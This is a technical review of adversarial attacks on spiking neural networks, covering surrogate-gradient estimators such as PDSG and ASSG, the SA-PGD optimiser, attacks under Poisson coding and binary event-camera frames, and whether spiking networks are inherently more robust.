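*Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks*, which introduced PDSG, shows that the best surrogate for attacking a network can be the worst for training it. A spiking ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with PDSG reached 90.69% clean accuracy, while training with five fixed surrogates gave between 93.25% and 95.01%. But PDSG was the most effective surrogate for attacking each of the six trained networks with FGSM at 8/255.

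### PDSG: a curve as wide as the spread of potentials

PDSG starts from a way to estimate a slope without a derivative. Move a potential u up and down by the same amount zδ, where z is a random number from the standard normal distribution and δ sets the scale, and see whether the spike changes:

z·(s(u + zδ) − s(u − zδ)) / (2δ).

As before, let d = u − V_th be the distance from the threshold. If |zδ| is smaller than |d|, both moves end on the same side of the threshold and the estimate is zero. Otherwise it is |z|/(2δ). The average over all values of z is

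h(d) = exp(−d²/(2δ²)) / (δ·√(2π)),

which is a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on the threshold with standard deviation δ. It is also the exact slope of the neuron's average output when its potential contains normal noise of size δ.

PDSG sets δ to σ, the standard deviation of the membrane potential, on the argument that the moved potentials should have the same distribution as the real ones. It computes σ over all time steps, separately for each channel (a group of neurons that share a filter). As σ rises from 0.2 to 1, the surrogate curve widens and its height at the threshold falls from 2.0 to 0.4.

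The argument for δ = σ is loose. It assumes that potentials follow a normal distribution and that the potential in question is close to the mean. The second assumption fails near the threshold, where the surrogate matters most, because most neurons fire less than half the time and their mean potential is well below the threshold. The developers keep the distribution unchanged because a large change in firing would show up in a chip's power consumption. This would help an attacker avoid detection, but it gives no reason to expect a better gradient. The formula is better seen as a sensible rule of thumb, because a narrow curve would miss most potentials when they are widely spread.

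The low mean causes another problem. When the team plotted the gradients in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-18, most of them came from neurons below the threshold. An attack with this imbalance concentrates on making silent neurons fire and neglects the neurons it could silence. PDSG therefore shifts the curve to the right by half the spread:

h(d) = exp(−(d − σ/2)²/(2σ²)) / (σ·√(2π)).

With σ = 0.4 and no shift, a neuron 0.4 below the threshold and one 0.4 above it both have a gradient factor of 0.60. The shift changes these factors to 0.32 and 0.88, so three such silent neurons count about as much as one that fires. In the team's tests, the success rate rose as they increased the shift, then fell when the shift became too large. They used a shift of σ/2 in all other experiments.

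### What PDSG gains

On the standard ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, PDSG raised the success rate of FGSM at 8/255 from 52.36% with the training surrogate to 79.56%. An attacker gains much less by choosing well among fixed surrogates. For the five networks trained with fixed surrogates, PDSG beat the best fixed attack surrogate by 11 to 15 percentage points.

The advantage is less consistent when the attack takes many steps. These are success rates in percent:

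| Network and attack | Training surrogate | HART | PDSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10, FGSM at 8/255 | 45.37 | 38.89 | 82.71 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100, FGSM at 8/255 | 71.50 | 70.32 | 83.29 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10, PGD at 2/255 | 41.07 | 48.12 | 39.20 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100, PGD at 2/255 | 81.92 | 86.95 | 78.50 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, adversarially trained, PGD at 8/255 | 28.23 | 59.56 | 62.16 |

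PDSG performs much better than the training surrogate in single-step attacks, but worse under PGD at the smaller budget on two undefended networks. At 8/255, PGD succeeds on nearly every image against undefended networks with either surrogate, leaving little room for improvement.

The leak factor also appears to affect robustness much less when the attack uses PDSG. The supplement to the same work compares four ResNet-18 networks with leak factors from 0.25 to 1. With the training surrogate, the FGSM success rate falls from 63.79% to 40.57% as the leak factor rises, so networks that leak less look much more robust. With PDSG, it falls only from 82.88% to 77.98%.

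In the supplement, the team also ran Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients, on the adversarially trained ResNet-18. At 2/255 it succeeded on 44.79% of images, while PGD with PDSG succeeded on 10.68%. This gap is more worrying than the team's discussion suggests. If both rates count only images the network first classified correctly, its robust accuracy is about 81% under PGD and 50% under Square Attack.

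The team attributes this to the network having trained on PGD images at exactly that budget. But a network that is robust at 2/255 should resist any attack at 2/255, and Square Attack succeeded on only 29.79% of images against the undefended ResNet-18. Training on PGD images seems to have made the network harder to attack with gradients and easier to attack without them, which is a strong sign of gradient masking. Auto-PGD with PDSG succeeded on 21.56% of images, which is better than PGD but less than half the rate of Square Attack's random search on the same PGD-trained network.

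### ASSG: a limit on vanishing gradients

PDSG uses the same curve for every neuron in a channel, however much their potentials differ. ASSG, which Wang, Zhao and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in June 2026, sets the curve's sharpness separately for each neuron, time step and image.

The method builds on their measure of vanishing, G, which is the share of the surrogate's area that lies closer to the threshold than the neuron does. Take a family of surrogates of the form h(d) = α·k(αd), where k is a symmetric curve that never rises as the distance from the threshold grows, and α sets the sharpness. G then depends only on the product α|d|. The attacker wants the largest α that keeps G, on average, at or below a chosen limit A. Three steps give it:

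1. G rises more and more slowly as the distance grows, because its slope is twice the height of k, and k does not rise away from the threshold. A function of this kind is called concave.
2. For a concave function, the average of the outputs is at most the output at the average input. This is Jensen's inequality, and here it means that E[G(α|d|)] ≤ G(α·E|d|), where E stands for the average over the attack.
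3. Setting α = G⁻¹(A)/E|d| makes the right side equal to A, so the average of G cannot exceed A.

For the arctangent surrogate, G⁻¹(A) is (2/π)·tan(πA/2), which is about 3.07 when A = 0.87. This makes α 7.7 for a neuron that is on average 0.4 from its threshold, 61 for one 0.05 away, and 1.5 for one 2 away. With a fixed α of 2, G would be 0.90 for the neuron 2 away but only 0.10 for the neuron 0.05 away, whose curve would be much flatter than it needs to be.

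The average of G can be well below the limit. Suppose a neuron's distance alternates between 0.1 and 0.7, so it averages 0.4 and α is again 7.7. G then alternates between 0.56 and 0.93 and averages 0.74, below the limit of 0.87. In a real network, however, Wang and colleagues found that the values of G clustered tightly around the chosen limit.

The proof bounds how much the gradient vanishes at each neuron, but it does not show that the resulting image gradient points in a useful direction or which A is best. The attacker searches for A by testing two values inside a range, dropping the part of the range beyond the worse one, and repeating. For the main results, Wang and colleagues searched between 0.82 and 0.90 and reported the best result for each network, although they found that the exact value made little difference.

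### Learning the distance during the attack

The attacker doesn't know a neuron's average distance in advance, because the image changes at every step. ASSG therefore keeps two running averages for each neuron, time step and image. M tracks the distance from the threshold, and D tracks how far the distance strays from M:

M ← 0.9·M + 0.1·|d|

D ← 0.9·D + 0.1·| |d| − M |

α = G⁻¹(A) / (M + 1.5·D)

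The D term makes the curve somewhat flatter for neurons whose distance varies a lot, because M may underestimate their true average. M starts at 1 and D at 0.

These averages take time to settle. For a neuron that stays 0.2 from its threshold throughout the attack, the denominator in the last line should be 0.2. It is still 0.90 after ten steps, which makes the curve more than four times too flat, and 0.24 after 50. This delay probably helps explain why the loss rose more slowly with ASSG than with STBP or HART at first, and why ASSG overtook them later, so a ten-step test would miss most of ASSG's advantage.

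With ASSG, the gradient at a given image can change as the running averages change, so PGD may return to an image and then move on to new ones. Stopping at the first repeated image, as Doldo and colleagues' method does, could therefore end the attack too early.

ASSG uses more memory than STBP because it stores M and D for the whole network. In a test of 100 attack steps on 256 CIFAR-10 images, ASSG took 15.4 seconds and used 13.6 gigabytes, compared with 11.3 seconds and 9.5 gigabytes for STBP. PDSG took 13.7 seconds and RGA took 8.0 seconds. The search for A adds more runs.

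### SA-PGD: smaller steps for unstable pixels

PGD and Auto-PGD had not fully converged on adversarially trained spiking networks after hundreds of steps, even with the better gradients from ASSG. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the loss is very uneven and that the gradients are still inaccurate.

The sign step works poorly with such gradients. When a neuron starts or stops firing, the estimated gradient of a pixel can change sign abruptly. PGD moves that pixel by the full step each time, as it would a pixel whose gradient never changes sign. Auto-PGD shortens its steps when progress stalls, but for all pixels at once.

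Stable Adaptive PGD (SA-PGD) adjusts the step for each pixel value separately. Write g for the current gradient and η for the step size, which follows Auto-PGD's schedule. Each step then consists of three updates, with squares, roots and divisions applied to each value separately:

m ← 0.5·m + g/‖g‖₁

v ← 0.8·v + g²/‖g²‖₁

x ← the projection of x + clip(η·m/√v, −η, η)

Here m is momentum, an average weighted toward recent gradients, and v tracks the size of recent gradients regardless of sign. Suppose two pixels have gradients of equal size, but one gradient keeps its sign while the other alternates. The first pixel's gradients add up in m and the second's mostly cancel, while v is the same for both, so the first pixel eventually moves three times as far per step. The clip then prevents any value from moving by more than η.

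The program probably doesn't compute the formula as printed. The printed formula divides by sums over all the input values, so the first step on a CIFAR-10 image with gradients of similar size would be only about η/55. The clip would then almost never have an effect, although Wang and colleagues credit it with much of the method's stability. If the program divides by averages instead, the first step is an ordinary sign step of size η, and later steps shrink only where the gradient is unstable.

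Their evidence for the clip comes from a comparison with Adam-PGD, a version of the attack that does not clip individual steps. It is based on Adam, a common training algorithm that also scales each step by recent gradient sizes. Adam-PGD beat Auto-PGD when the number of steps was small but fell behind with more steps, while SA-PGD was the best attack at every number of steps they tried. SA-PGD and Adam-PGD also normalise gradients differently and use different momentum settings, so the clip may not account for the whole difference between them.

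### The comparison at 100 steps

Wang and colleagues trained a 19-layer spiking ResNet with four time steps on CIFAR-10, using five-step PGD with steps of 4/255 to make the training images. The network classified 78.69% of clean images correctly. They then attacked it at 8/255 for 100 steps. The figures are success rates in percent:

| Gradient estimate | Auto-PGD | SA-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| RGA | 63.94 | 65.08 |
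| BPTR | 66.45 | 66.85 |
| PDSG | 69.31 | 68.76 |
| STBP with the training surrogate | 75.38 | 75.11 |
| HART | 77.22 | 79.49 |
| ASSG | 84.06 | 88.44 |

STBP with Auto-PGD, the usual choice, succeeds on 75.38% of images, and ASSG with SA-PGD succeeds on 88.44%. Switching to the second attack lowers the network's measured robust accuracy from about 19% to 9% if the success rates count only images it first classified correctly, or from about 25% to 12% if they count all images. Either way, the network appears roughly twice as robust under the usual attack.

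SA-PGD adds more than four points to ASSG and two to HART, but barely helps STBP and slightly weakens PDSG. A better search seems to help only when the gradients are good enough to guide it.

When Wang and colleagues searched for the best single value of α for an arctangent and used it throughout the network, SA-PGD succeeded on 84.04% of images. Tuning this one fixed curve accounted for about two thirds of the improvement over the training surrogate (STBP), and adapting the curve to each neuron accounted for the other third. Adaptation mattered more for the other shapes, raising the success rate from 81.07% to 89.53% with a triangle and from 77.90% to 86.82% with a rectangle.

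The pattern held for networks with other defences. One of these was TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean images against consistent predictions under attack. Another added a penalty that makes the network's gradients sparse:

| Training method on CIFAR-10 | STBP with Auto-PGD (%) | ASSG with SA-PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with a weight penalty | 70.81 | 86.44 |
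| TRADES | 66.27 | 79.56 |
| Adversarial training with a sparse-gradient penalty | 60.82 | 77.00 |

The defences rank in the same order under both attacks, but the sparse-gradient penalty's lead over TRADES shrinks from 5.5 points to 2.6. Part of the penalty's apparent benefit may have come from giving the attacker less information. On CIFAR-100, the STBP attack succeeded on 82.84% to 88.22% of images, and ASSG with SA-PGD raised the success rate by about five points.

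The result can exceed 88.44%. Increasing the weight on D from 1.5 to 3.5 raised it to 89.30%, though Wang and colleagues leave the explanation to future work. The loss also kept rising well past 100 steps and began to level off only near 1,000.

### Parallel spiking neurons

ASSG needs to know only how far each potential is from its threshold, so it works with any neuron that compares the two. RGA and HART rely on more specific assumptions about how the neuron behaves. The table shows success rates in percent for SA-PGD on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with different neurons:

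| Neuron | RGA | PDSG | HART | STBP | ASSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIF, with the update rule used in this report | 63.11 | 65.27 | 73.50 | 73.15 | 82.40 |
| No leak | 67.04 | 68.13 | 65.22 | 76.54 | 90.47 |
| Parallel spiking neuron | Not applicable | 69.27 | 43.43 | 78.62 | 98.56 |

The most striking result is for the parallel spiking neuron, whose network has a clean accuracy of 77.37%. If the attack success rates count only images the network first classified correctly, its robust accuracy is about 44% when tested with HART and 17% with STBP, but only about 1% with ASSG, so the adversarial training had produced almost no real robustness.

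This resembles what happens when a conventional network trains on one-step attacks. The training attack was a five-step PGD with a fixed arctangent surrogate, and the network may have ended up with potentials for which that surrogate gives poor gradients. Its adversarial training images would then have been weak, and later attacks with the same surrogate would fail for the same reason. Wang and colleagues say that most adversarial training of spiking networks uses five to ten PGD steps with the training surrogate, which they consider far too weak. The comparison includes no gradient-free attack, so it can't show whether even ASSG misses adversarial examples on the other networks.

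### Why the rankings conflict

RGA and PDSG usually beat STBP in the original tests, but STBP beat both every time in tests on CIFAR-10 networks with direct coding by Wang and colleagues, who attribute the difference to the earlier studies' ten-step tests. Those tests favour estimators that raise the loss quickly at first.

Some of the evidence fits this explanation. In Bu and colleagues' tests, RGA beat STBP most clearly with FGSM, which takes one step. PDSG's largest gains also came with FGSM, and under PGD at 2/255 it had already fallen behind STBP on two networks. But the explanation requires an early lead for RGA and PDSG over STBP, and when Wang and colleagues describe how the loss rises, they report an early lead only for STBP and HART over ASSG.

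Other results suggest that the target network matters at least as much as the number of steps. Hao and colleagues ran short PGD attacks on two versions of a VGG-11 for CIFAR-100. On the ordinary version, RGA and STBP were nearly equal, at 99.92% and 99.86%. On the adversarially trained version, STBP reached 86.56% and RGA 83.35%. The ranking that Wang and colleagues found after 100 steps can therefore appear within ten steps if the network has a defence.

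Adversarial training alone doesn't determine how well each surrogate works either. On the adversarially trained ResNet-18 in the PDSG experiments, Auto-PGD succeeded on 41.39% of images with STBP, 57.37% with RGA and 71.92% with PDSG. STBP did much worse than the other two even with a stronger attack than PGD, though the supplement doesn't give the number of steps.

Some differences between the studies are unlikely to be the cause. Wang and colleagues varied the neuron, the number of time steps and the depth of the network, and RGA and PDSG remained weaker than STBP. The studies also used different surrogates under the name STBP. The PDSG team trained and attacked with a rectangle of total width 2, while Wang and colleagues mostly used a triangle. But in the PDSG team's own FGSM tests, the triangle was usually the weaker attack, so it should have made STBP weaker in Wang and colleagues' later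 study.

The strength of the adversarial training is a more likely cause. The PDSG team trained their network at 2/255 and got a clean accuracy of 90.65%, while Wang and colleagues trained at 8/255 and got 78.69%. Square Attack's success suggests that the PDSG team's network had misleading gradients. These would weaken STBP with the training surrogate most, because the network had trained against that kind of attack. PDSG's results may also depend on how the tester groups the images. Wang and colleagues point out that PDSG computes σ over a whole batch, so the surrogate curve for one image can change with the other images in the batch.

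The number of steps is probably part of the answer, but nobody has separated its effect from that of the differences in training. Both teams have released their code, so someone could attack the same trained networks with every estimator and record the success rates after 10, 100 and 1,000 steps.

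## Random and binary spike inputs

Some spiking networks receive spikes instead of pixel values. Under Poisson coding, the attacker still changes the image within the L-infinity budget, but a random encoder with no derivative converts the image to spikes before it reaches the network. Attackers handle this encoder by averaging over its random outputs. Recordings from event cameras may contain only zeros and ones. An L-infinity budget is useless for such values, because a budget below 1 allows no changes and a budget of 1 allows every value to change. Attackers instead limit how many values they change.

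### A derivative for the Poisson encoder

The derivative of a single Poisson encoding is zero almost everywhere, but the average loss over all possible encodings has a useful slope. Take one pixel of brightness x and one time step, and write L(1) for the loss if the pixel spikes and L(0) if it doesn't. The average loss is

x·L(1) + (1 − x)·L(0),

and its slope is L(1) − L(0). Measuring this difference directly takes at least one extra forward pass for every input value at every time step, or 12,288 passes for a CIFAR-10 image with four time steps.

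The straight-through estimate avoids this by using the gradient that backpropagation gives at the input spikes. The attacker treats the encoder as if it passed on its mean, which is x itself and has a derivative of 1. With s_0[t] for the input spikes at step t, the estimate is

∂L/∂x ≈ ∂L/∂s_0[1] + ∂L/∂s_0[2] + … + ∂L/∂s_0[T].

*Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) traces the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. It says the estimate is biased, and that its sign is right for a single layer of neurons but not guaranteed to be right through several. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) notes that some researchers use "straight-through" to mean a crude constant slope, while others mean a linear approximation to the difference L(1) − L(0). For a Poisson encoder, both lead to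 the formula above.

Sharmin and colleagues used the same approximation in 2020. They replaced the input spikes with their average over time when they passed gradients back through the first layer's weights. Their networks ran for at least 100 time steps, so the average was close to the pixel's brightness, but it is a much rougher estimate with four time steps.

### Averaging over encodings

The encoder adds a lot of noise. A pixel of brightness x produces spikes with variance x(1 − x) (*RSC-SNN*, 2024), so the average for a mid-grey pixel over four time steps has a standard deviation of 0.25, about eight times a budget of 8/255. *Improving Generalization and Robustness in SNNs Through Signed Rate Encoding* (Mukhoty, AlQuabeh and Gu, 2025) calculates that two encodings of the same CIFAR-10 image differ on average in 994 of 3,072 values at each time step.

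In the earlier linear example, the attack shifts the output by 0.96, much more than the shift of about 0.11 from encoding noise over four time steps. But the attacker has to know the sign of each gradient, and the noise affects the gradients too.

Expectation over transformation (EOT) reduces this problem. The attacker tries to raise the average loss over random encodings, and uses the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

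1. Encode the current image several times with fresh random numbers.
2. Compute a straight-through gradient for each encoding.
3. Average these gradients, take the sign, and update the image as in ordinary PGD.

Suppose an image has two pixels, the network runs for one time step, and the loss is s_1·(1 − 3s_2), where s_1 and s_2 are the two input spikes. The gradient for the first pixel is 1 if the second pixel does not spike and −2 if it does. If the second pixel has a brightness of 0.2, five typical encodings give gradients of 1, 1, −2, 1 and 1. Their average is 0.4, which is also the exact slope of the average loss, so the attacker should brighten the first pixel.

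In this example, an attacker who uses a single encoding gets the wrong sign 20% of the time. Averaging two encodings raises this to 36%, because one gradient of −2 outweighs one gradient of 1. Averaging ten lowers it to 12%, and averaging fifty to about 1%.

PGD does some of this averaging anyway if it draws a new encoding at each step. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* makes a similar point about BPDA, whose approximate gradients become useful when averaged over many iterations.

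EOT removes random error but not the bias of the straight-through estimate, and it can't replace that estimate. *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* (2020) notes that EOT needs a differentiable transformation, and recommends random, non-differentiable ones as a defence for that reason. A Poisson encoder is random and non-differentiable, so the attacker needs both EOT and the straight-through estimate.

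### Results under Poisson coding

Wang and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with Poisson coding, using 50 steps of SA-PGD and ten encodings per step. That is 500 gradient computations per image, compared with 100 in their main tests on direct coding. The network classified 71.81% of clean images correctly, about seven points fewer than the same design with direct coding. These are the success rates at 8/255:

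| Gradient estimate | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| HART | 63.60 |
| ASSG | 62.84 |
| STBP | 60.64 |
| RGA | 59.37 |
| BPTR | 58.59 |
| PDSG | 57.14 |

ASSG beat HART by nine points with direct coding, and probably lost that lead here because of its settings. To cope with the noise, Wang and colleagues made ASSG's running averages change ten times more slowly and updated them only once per step. For a neuron that stays 0.2 from its threshold, the estimate that sets the surrogate's width should be 0.2, but with these settings it is still about 1.05 after 50 steps. This makes the surrogate curve five times too flat, which the search for the best vanishing limit can only partly correct. A longer attack might well put ASSG ahead again.

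*Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* reports that PGD at 8/255 succeeded on at most 42.30% of images against an undefended ResNet-18 with Poisson coding, whichever estimator it used. That is lower than the 63.60% for the attack by Wang and colleagues on an adversarially trained network, which should be harder to fool. The two studies may count success differently, but this doesn't remove the gap. Even if the 63.60% includes images that the network misclassified before the attack, the attack still succeeded on about 49% of the rest. The undefended network probably looks robust because the attack on it was weaker.

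Other evaluations average the gradient over very few random encodings. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion* (2023), for example, used Sharmin and colleagues' gradient with two encodings per step. Kim and colleagues found that Poisson-coded networks were up to 20 percentage points more accurate under attack than directly coded ones, but they attributed this to the approximate gradient making the attack ineffective.

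Random encoding also makes it harder to tell whether an attack succeeded, because the network can give different answers for the same image on different runs, even without an attack. A single wrong answer may therefore be due to the encoding. A tester should run both the attacked image and the clean image through several new encodings and compare their error rates.

### Why L-infinity budgets fail on binary frames

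An event camera records changes in brightness, called events. Software groups these events into a few frames, often ten, each with one channel for increases and one for decreases. Integer frames store the number of events at each pixel, while binary frames store only whether there was at least one. Most chips for spiking networks accept only binary input.

FGSM and PGD run on integer frames without modification. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* measured a PGD success rate of 45.94% on CIFAR10-DVS at 8/255, using the surrogate gradient from training. Wang and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained network on the same dataset and raised the success rate from 36.10% with STBP and Auto-PGD to 49.10% with ASSG and SA-PGD. These attacks are mathematically valid, but they produce inputs that no camera can record, since a change of 8/255 turns a count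 of 3 into about 3.03.

A value in a binary frame either flips or stays the same, so any ε below 1 allows no change, while ε = 1 allows the attacker to flip any value and so replace the recording with any other. Small PGD steps have no effect either, since a 0 moved to 0.03 rounds back to 0.

Attackers therefore limit the number of changed values, known as the L0 norm. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) notes that other norms add nothing for binary inputs. Each flip changes a value by exactly 1, so the L2 norm of 100 flips is always 10, and an L2 budget is equivalent to a limit on the number of flips.

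Under an L0 budget of k flips, the equivalent of the FGSM step flips the k values that most increase the linearised loss. Flipping a value from 0 to 1 changes this loss by that value's gradient g_i, and flipping it from 1 to 0 changes the loss by −g_i. Mukhoty and colleagues proved that this choice is the best one for their sparse encoding attack, which flips up to k spikes per time step after a Poisson encoder has produced them. The attacker needs access to the spikes themselves, not only to the image.

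Comparing their attack with an image attack requires converting the image budget into a number of spike flips. If the encoder uses the same random numbers before and after the change, an image perturbation of 8/255 flips at most about 96 of 3,072 values per time step on average. Mukhoty and colleagues instead calculate how much the perturbation changes the expected difference between two independent encodings. Mid-grey pixels contribute nothing to that measure, even though the attacker can change their firing rates as much as any other pixel's.

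Early attacks on spikes were simpler. *Adversarial Training for Probabilistic Spiking Neural Networks* (2018) tested attacks that add, remove or flip spikes, and found that removing a few spikes was especially damaging when each input neuron sent only one. *Input-Specific and Universal Adversarial Attack Generation for Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) describes other early attacks that changed spikes by trial and error along the border or in the corners of the frame.

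### Turning gradients into flips

Liang and colleagues designed their 2020 attack to follow gradients while keeping the input binary. Each iteration computes an STBP gradient for every input value at every time step, then converts it into changes of −1, 0 or +1:

1. Scale the absolute gradients to lie between 0 and 1.
2. Keep each value's gradient with a probability equal to its scaled size, and set the others to zero.
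3. Take the sign of what remains.
4. Cancel any change that would produce a value other than 0 or 1.

Here is the conversion for four values, with the largest gradient scaled to 1:

| Current value | Gradient | Chance of being kept | Change if kept | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 100% | +1 | 1 |
| 0 | −0.4 | 50% | None, since −1 is invalid | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 25% | None, since 2 is invalid | 1 |
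| 1 | −0.6 | 75% | −1 | 0 |

The random selection keeps the perturbation small. On N-MNIST, an event-camera version of the MNIST digits, it removed more than 96% of the nonzero gradients. For images with Poisson coding, the attacker averages the −1, 0 and +1 changes over time, adds the average to the image and encodes the modified image again.

The conversion can't work if every gradient is zero. With a rectangular surrogate, this happened at the first step for 130 of 500 N-MNIST recordings and 436 of 500 MNIST images. The attack then selects each value at random with a small probability γ and flips it, which may move the potentials back into the range where the surrogate gradient is nonzero. A large γ flips more values than necessary, while a small one may require several attempts. Liang and colleagues recommend γ = 0.05.

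Random flips often failed to restore the gradient in networks trained with cross-entropy. Targeted attacks on N-MNIST succeeded only 16.78% of the time against such a network, compared with 99.44% for one trained with squared error. The networks trained with cross-entropy fired more spikes in their second-to-last layer during the attack, so Liang and colleagues raised that layer's threshold while generating the adversarial examples, then tested the examples on the original network. The success rate of untargeted attacks rose to almost 100% on all four of their main datasets.

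Their budget is hard to interpret. They divide the L2 norm of the change by the number of points and limit the result to 0.08 in their strictest test. If every value at every time step counts as a point, flipping every value in an N-MNIST recording would give only about 0.005, so the limit would never constrain the attack. They probably computed a different average. A limit of 0.08 would allow 0.64% of the values to flip if it applies to the root-mean-square change, and 8% if it applies to the mean absolute change.

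### The sparse dynamic attack

Later tests showed that this method changes far more values than necessary. On CIFAR10-DVS, it fooled a spiking ResNet-18 on all 100 sampled recordings but changed a median of 2,191 values. The sparse dynamic attack, from the same 2025 work as PDSG, needed a median of 303.

It first adds changes until the network is wrong:

1. Compute the gradient of the margin between the correct class's score and the highest wrong score.
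2. Among the values whose flip should reduce the margin, pick the ten with the largest gradients. Pick 20 in the next round, then 30, and so on.
3. Flip each of these values on its own, run the network, and measure how the margin changes.
4. Keep the flips that really reduce the margin, apply them together, and repeat.

The third step matters because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, while a flip moves the value across its whole range. This step also takes most of the computation, with 550 test runs in the first ten rounds, although the attacker can run many of them in parallel.

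The attack then removes unnecessary flips. It sorts them by measured effect and uses a binary search to find how many of the weakest it can undo while the network still gives the wrong answer. For 300 flips, this takes about nine tests.

The attack succeeded on 82% of the CIFAR10-DVS recordings with a budget of fewer than 800 changed values. Each recording has 10 frames of 128 × 128 pixels with two channels, or 327,680 values, so 800 is 0.24% of them. SpikeFool, an earlier attack that rounds a sparse continuous perturbation to zeros and ones, succeeded on at most 70% within the same budget.

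The choice of surrogate mattered here too. Replacing PDSG with HART gave 57%, and replacing it with RGA gave 34%. The training surrogate gave 78%, which is too close to PDSG's result to reliably distinguish the two with 100 recordings.

A fixed count of 800 changes is a very different budget on other datasets. The attack succeeded 52% of the time on DVS-Gesture, whose recordings have the same dimensions, and 99% of the time on N-MNIST. But N-MNIST recordings are much smaller, and 800 changes equal more than a quarter of the spikes in a typical one.

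*Raw Event-Based Adversarial Attacks for Spiking Neural Networks with Configurable Latencies* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2025) attacks the event stream before software groups it into frames. The attack lets spikes take continuous values during the search and adds penalties that keep the changes sparse.

### Moving spikes in time

The attack in *Time Is All It Takes* moves spikes between frames without adding or deleting any. Each spike keeps its pixel and channel, and it can move only to a frame where that position is free. The budget can limit the number of frames each spike moves, the total distance moved by all spikes, or the number of spikes moved.

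The attack gives every possible move a score and converts the scores into probabilities. In the forward pass, it goes through the moves from most to least probable and accepts each one that fits the rules and the remaining budget, so the network always receives a valid recording. This selection has no useful derivative, so the backward pass uses the average recording that the probabilities would produce. PGD's sign step then updates the scores. In one test, using the average recording in both passes lowered the attack's success rate from 98.5% to 84.3%.

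These are the success rates in percent against a spiking ResNet-18 with ten binary frames:

| Budget | DVS-Gesture | CIFAR10-DVS |
|---|---|---|
| Each spike moves by at most one frame | 98.9 | 100 |
| All moves add up to at most 8,000 frames | 99.6 | 97.0 |
| At most 4,000 spikes move | 98.5 | 80.0 |

The limit of 4,000 covers 2.45% of the spikes on DVS-Gesture and 3.84% on CIFAR10-DVS. Integer frames were harder to attack. With a total of 8,000 frames of movement, the success rate on DVS-Gesture fell from 99.6% to 65.4%. The paper attributes this to how values change when a spike moves, since binary values switch fully on or off while integer counts change more gradually.

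*Time Is All It Takes* argues that such shifts resemble the ordinary timing noise of event cameras. That is doubtful for ten-frame recordings, because each frame covers a tenth of the recording and a small delay could move only spikes near a frame boundary into another frame. The attack was also much less effective with shorter frames. Against another network on DVS-Gesture, moving up to 4,000 spikes succeeded 98.9% of the time with ten binary frames but 13.3% with 40.

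Budgets for moving spikes and for flipping values are not directly comparable. Moving one spike empties one position and fills another, so 4,000 moves change up to 8,000 values. On CIFAR10-DVS, 4,000 moves had about the same success rate against a ResNet-18 as the sparse dynamic attack had with fewer than 800 changed values. Retiming is harder to detect by counting each pixel's spikes, but it has to change far more of the recording.

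## Whether spiking networks resist these attacks better

Undefended spiking networks are not reliably more robust than conventional ones. Where studies report an advantage under white-box PGD, it is about two or three percentage points, and the attacks on the spiking networks were probably weaker than those on the conventional ones. Studies of defences designed for spiking networks report much larger gains, but many of these shrink when the attacker takes more steps or tries more surrogates.

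### The case from Poisson coding and leak

In the best-known case for inherent robustness, Sharmin and colleagues (2020) proposed two sources of protection. A Poisson encoder with few time steps represents brightness coarsely, so a small change may barely alter the spikes. LIF neurons may also shrink a perturbation as it passes through the network. In a demonstration on one image, ReLU units left a perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.6 unchanged, while LIF neurons halved it. Sharmin and colleagues did not report how much the LIF neurons shrank the image itself in this demonstration, and shrinking both equally gives no protection.

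They compared conventional networks with spiking networks of the same design. The spiking networks started from converted conventional weights and then trained for 15 epochs with surrogate gradients. These are the percentages of images classified correctly in white-box attacks at 8/255, with seven PGD steps of 2/255:

| Network and data | Type | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-5, CIFAR-10 | Conventional | 90.0 | 10.4 | 1.8 |
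| | Spiking | 89.3 | 15.0 | 3.8 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Conventional | 88.0 | 28.9 | 1.9 |
| | Spiking | 86.1 | 31.3 | 4.9 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-100 | Conventional | 67.1 | 17.1 | 8.5 |
| | Spiking | 64.4 | 15.5 | 6.3 |

Their stronger evidence came from transfer attacks, which tested every network on the same adversarial images, generated using a separate conventional network. Under PGD, the spiking VGG-5 had 16.0% accuracy, compared with 9.3% for the conventional version. The spiking networks were also more accurate for the other two architectures, by 5.0 and 0.9 percentage points.

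Two further transfer experiments on VGG-5 support the proposed causes. Cutting the number of time steps from 150 to 50 raised accuracy under FGSM by about five points and lowered clean accuracy by only 1.4 points. A stronger leak raised accuracy under attack by three to six points. Converted networks, which ran for 300 to 2,000 steps, gained almost nothing from fewer steps, because such long runs average out the encoder's coarseness.

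### Did both kinds of network face equally strong attacks?

Another of their experiments suggests that they did not. Sharmin and colleagues made PGD images on one set of VGG-5 networks and tried them on a second set with different starting weights. The figures are the targets' accuracies in percent, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack:

| Target | Images from a conventional network | Images from a converted spiking network | Images from a spike-trained network |
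|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 4.7 | 31.7 | 13.8 |
| Spike-trained | 9.7 | 43.6 | 17.0 |

Adversarial images generated with the conventional network did the most damage, even to the spiking target. The conventional network's gradients were therefore more useful for attacking a spiking network than another spiking network's surrogate gradients. The conventional networks probably faced stronger attacks in the white-box tests, which could easily explain the spiking networks' lead of two or three points.

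Random encoding may have weakened the attack further, because the published algorithm computes each gradient from a single encoding. Over 100 time steps, the average encoded value of a mid-grey pixel has a standard deviation of 0.05, which is larger than the whole budget of 0.031.

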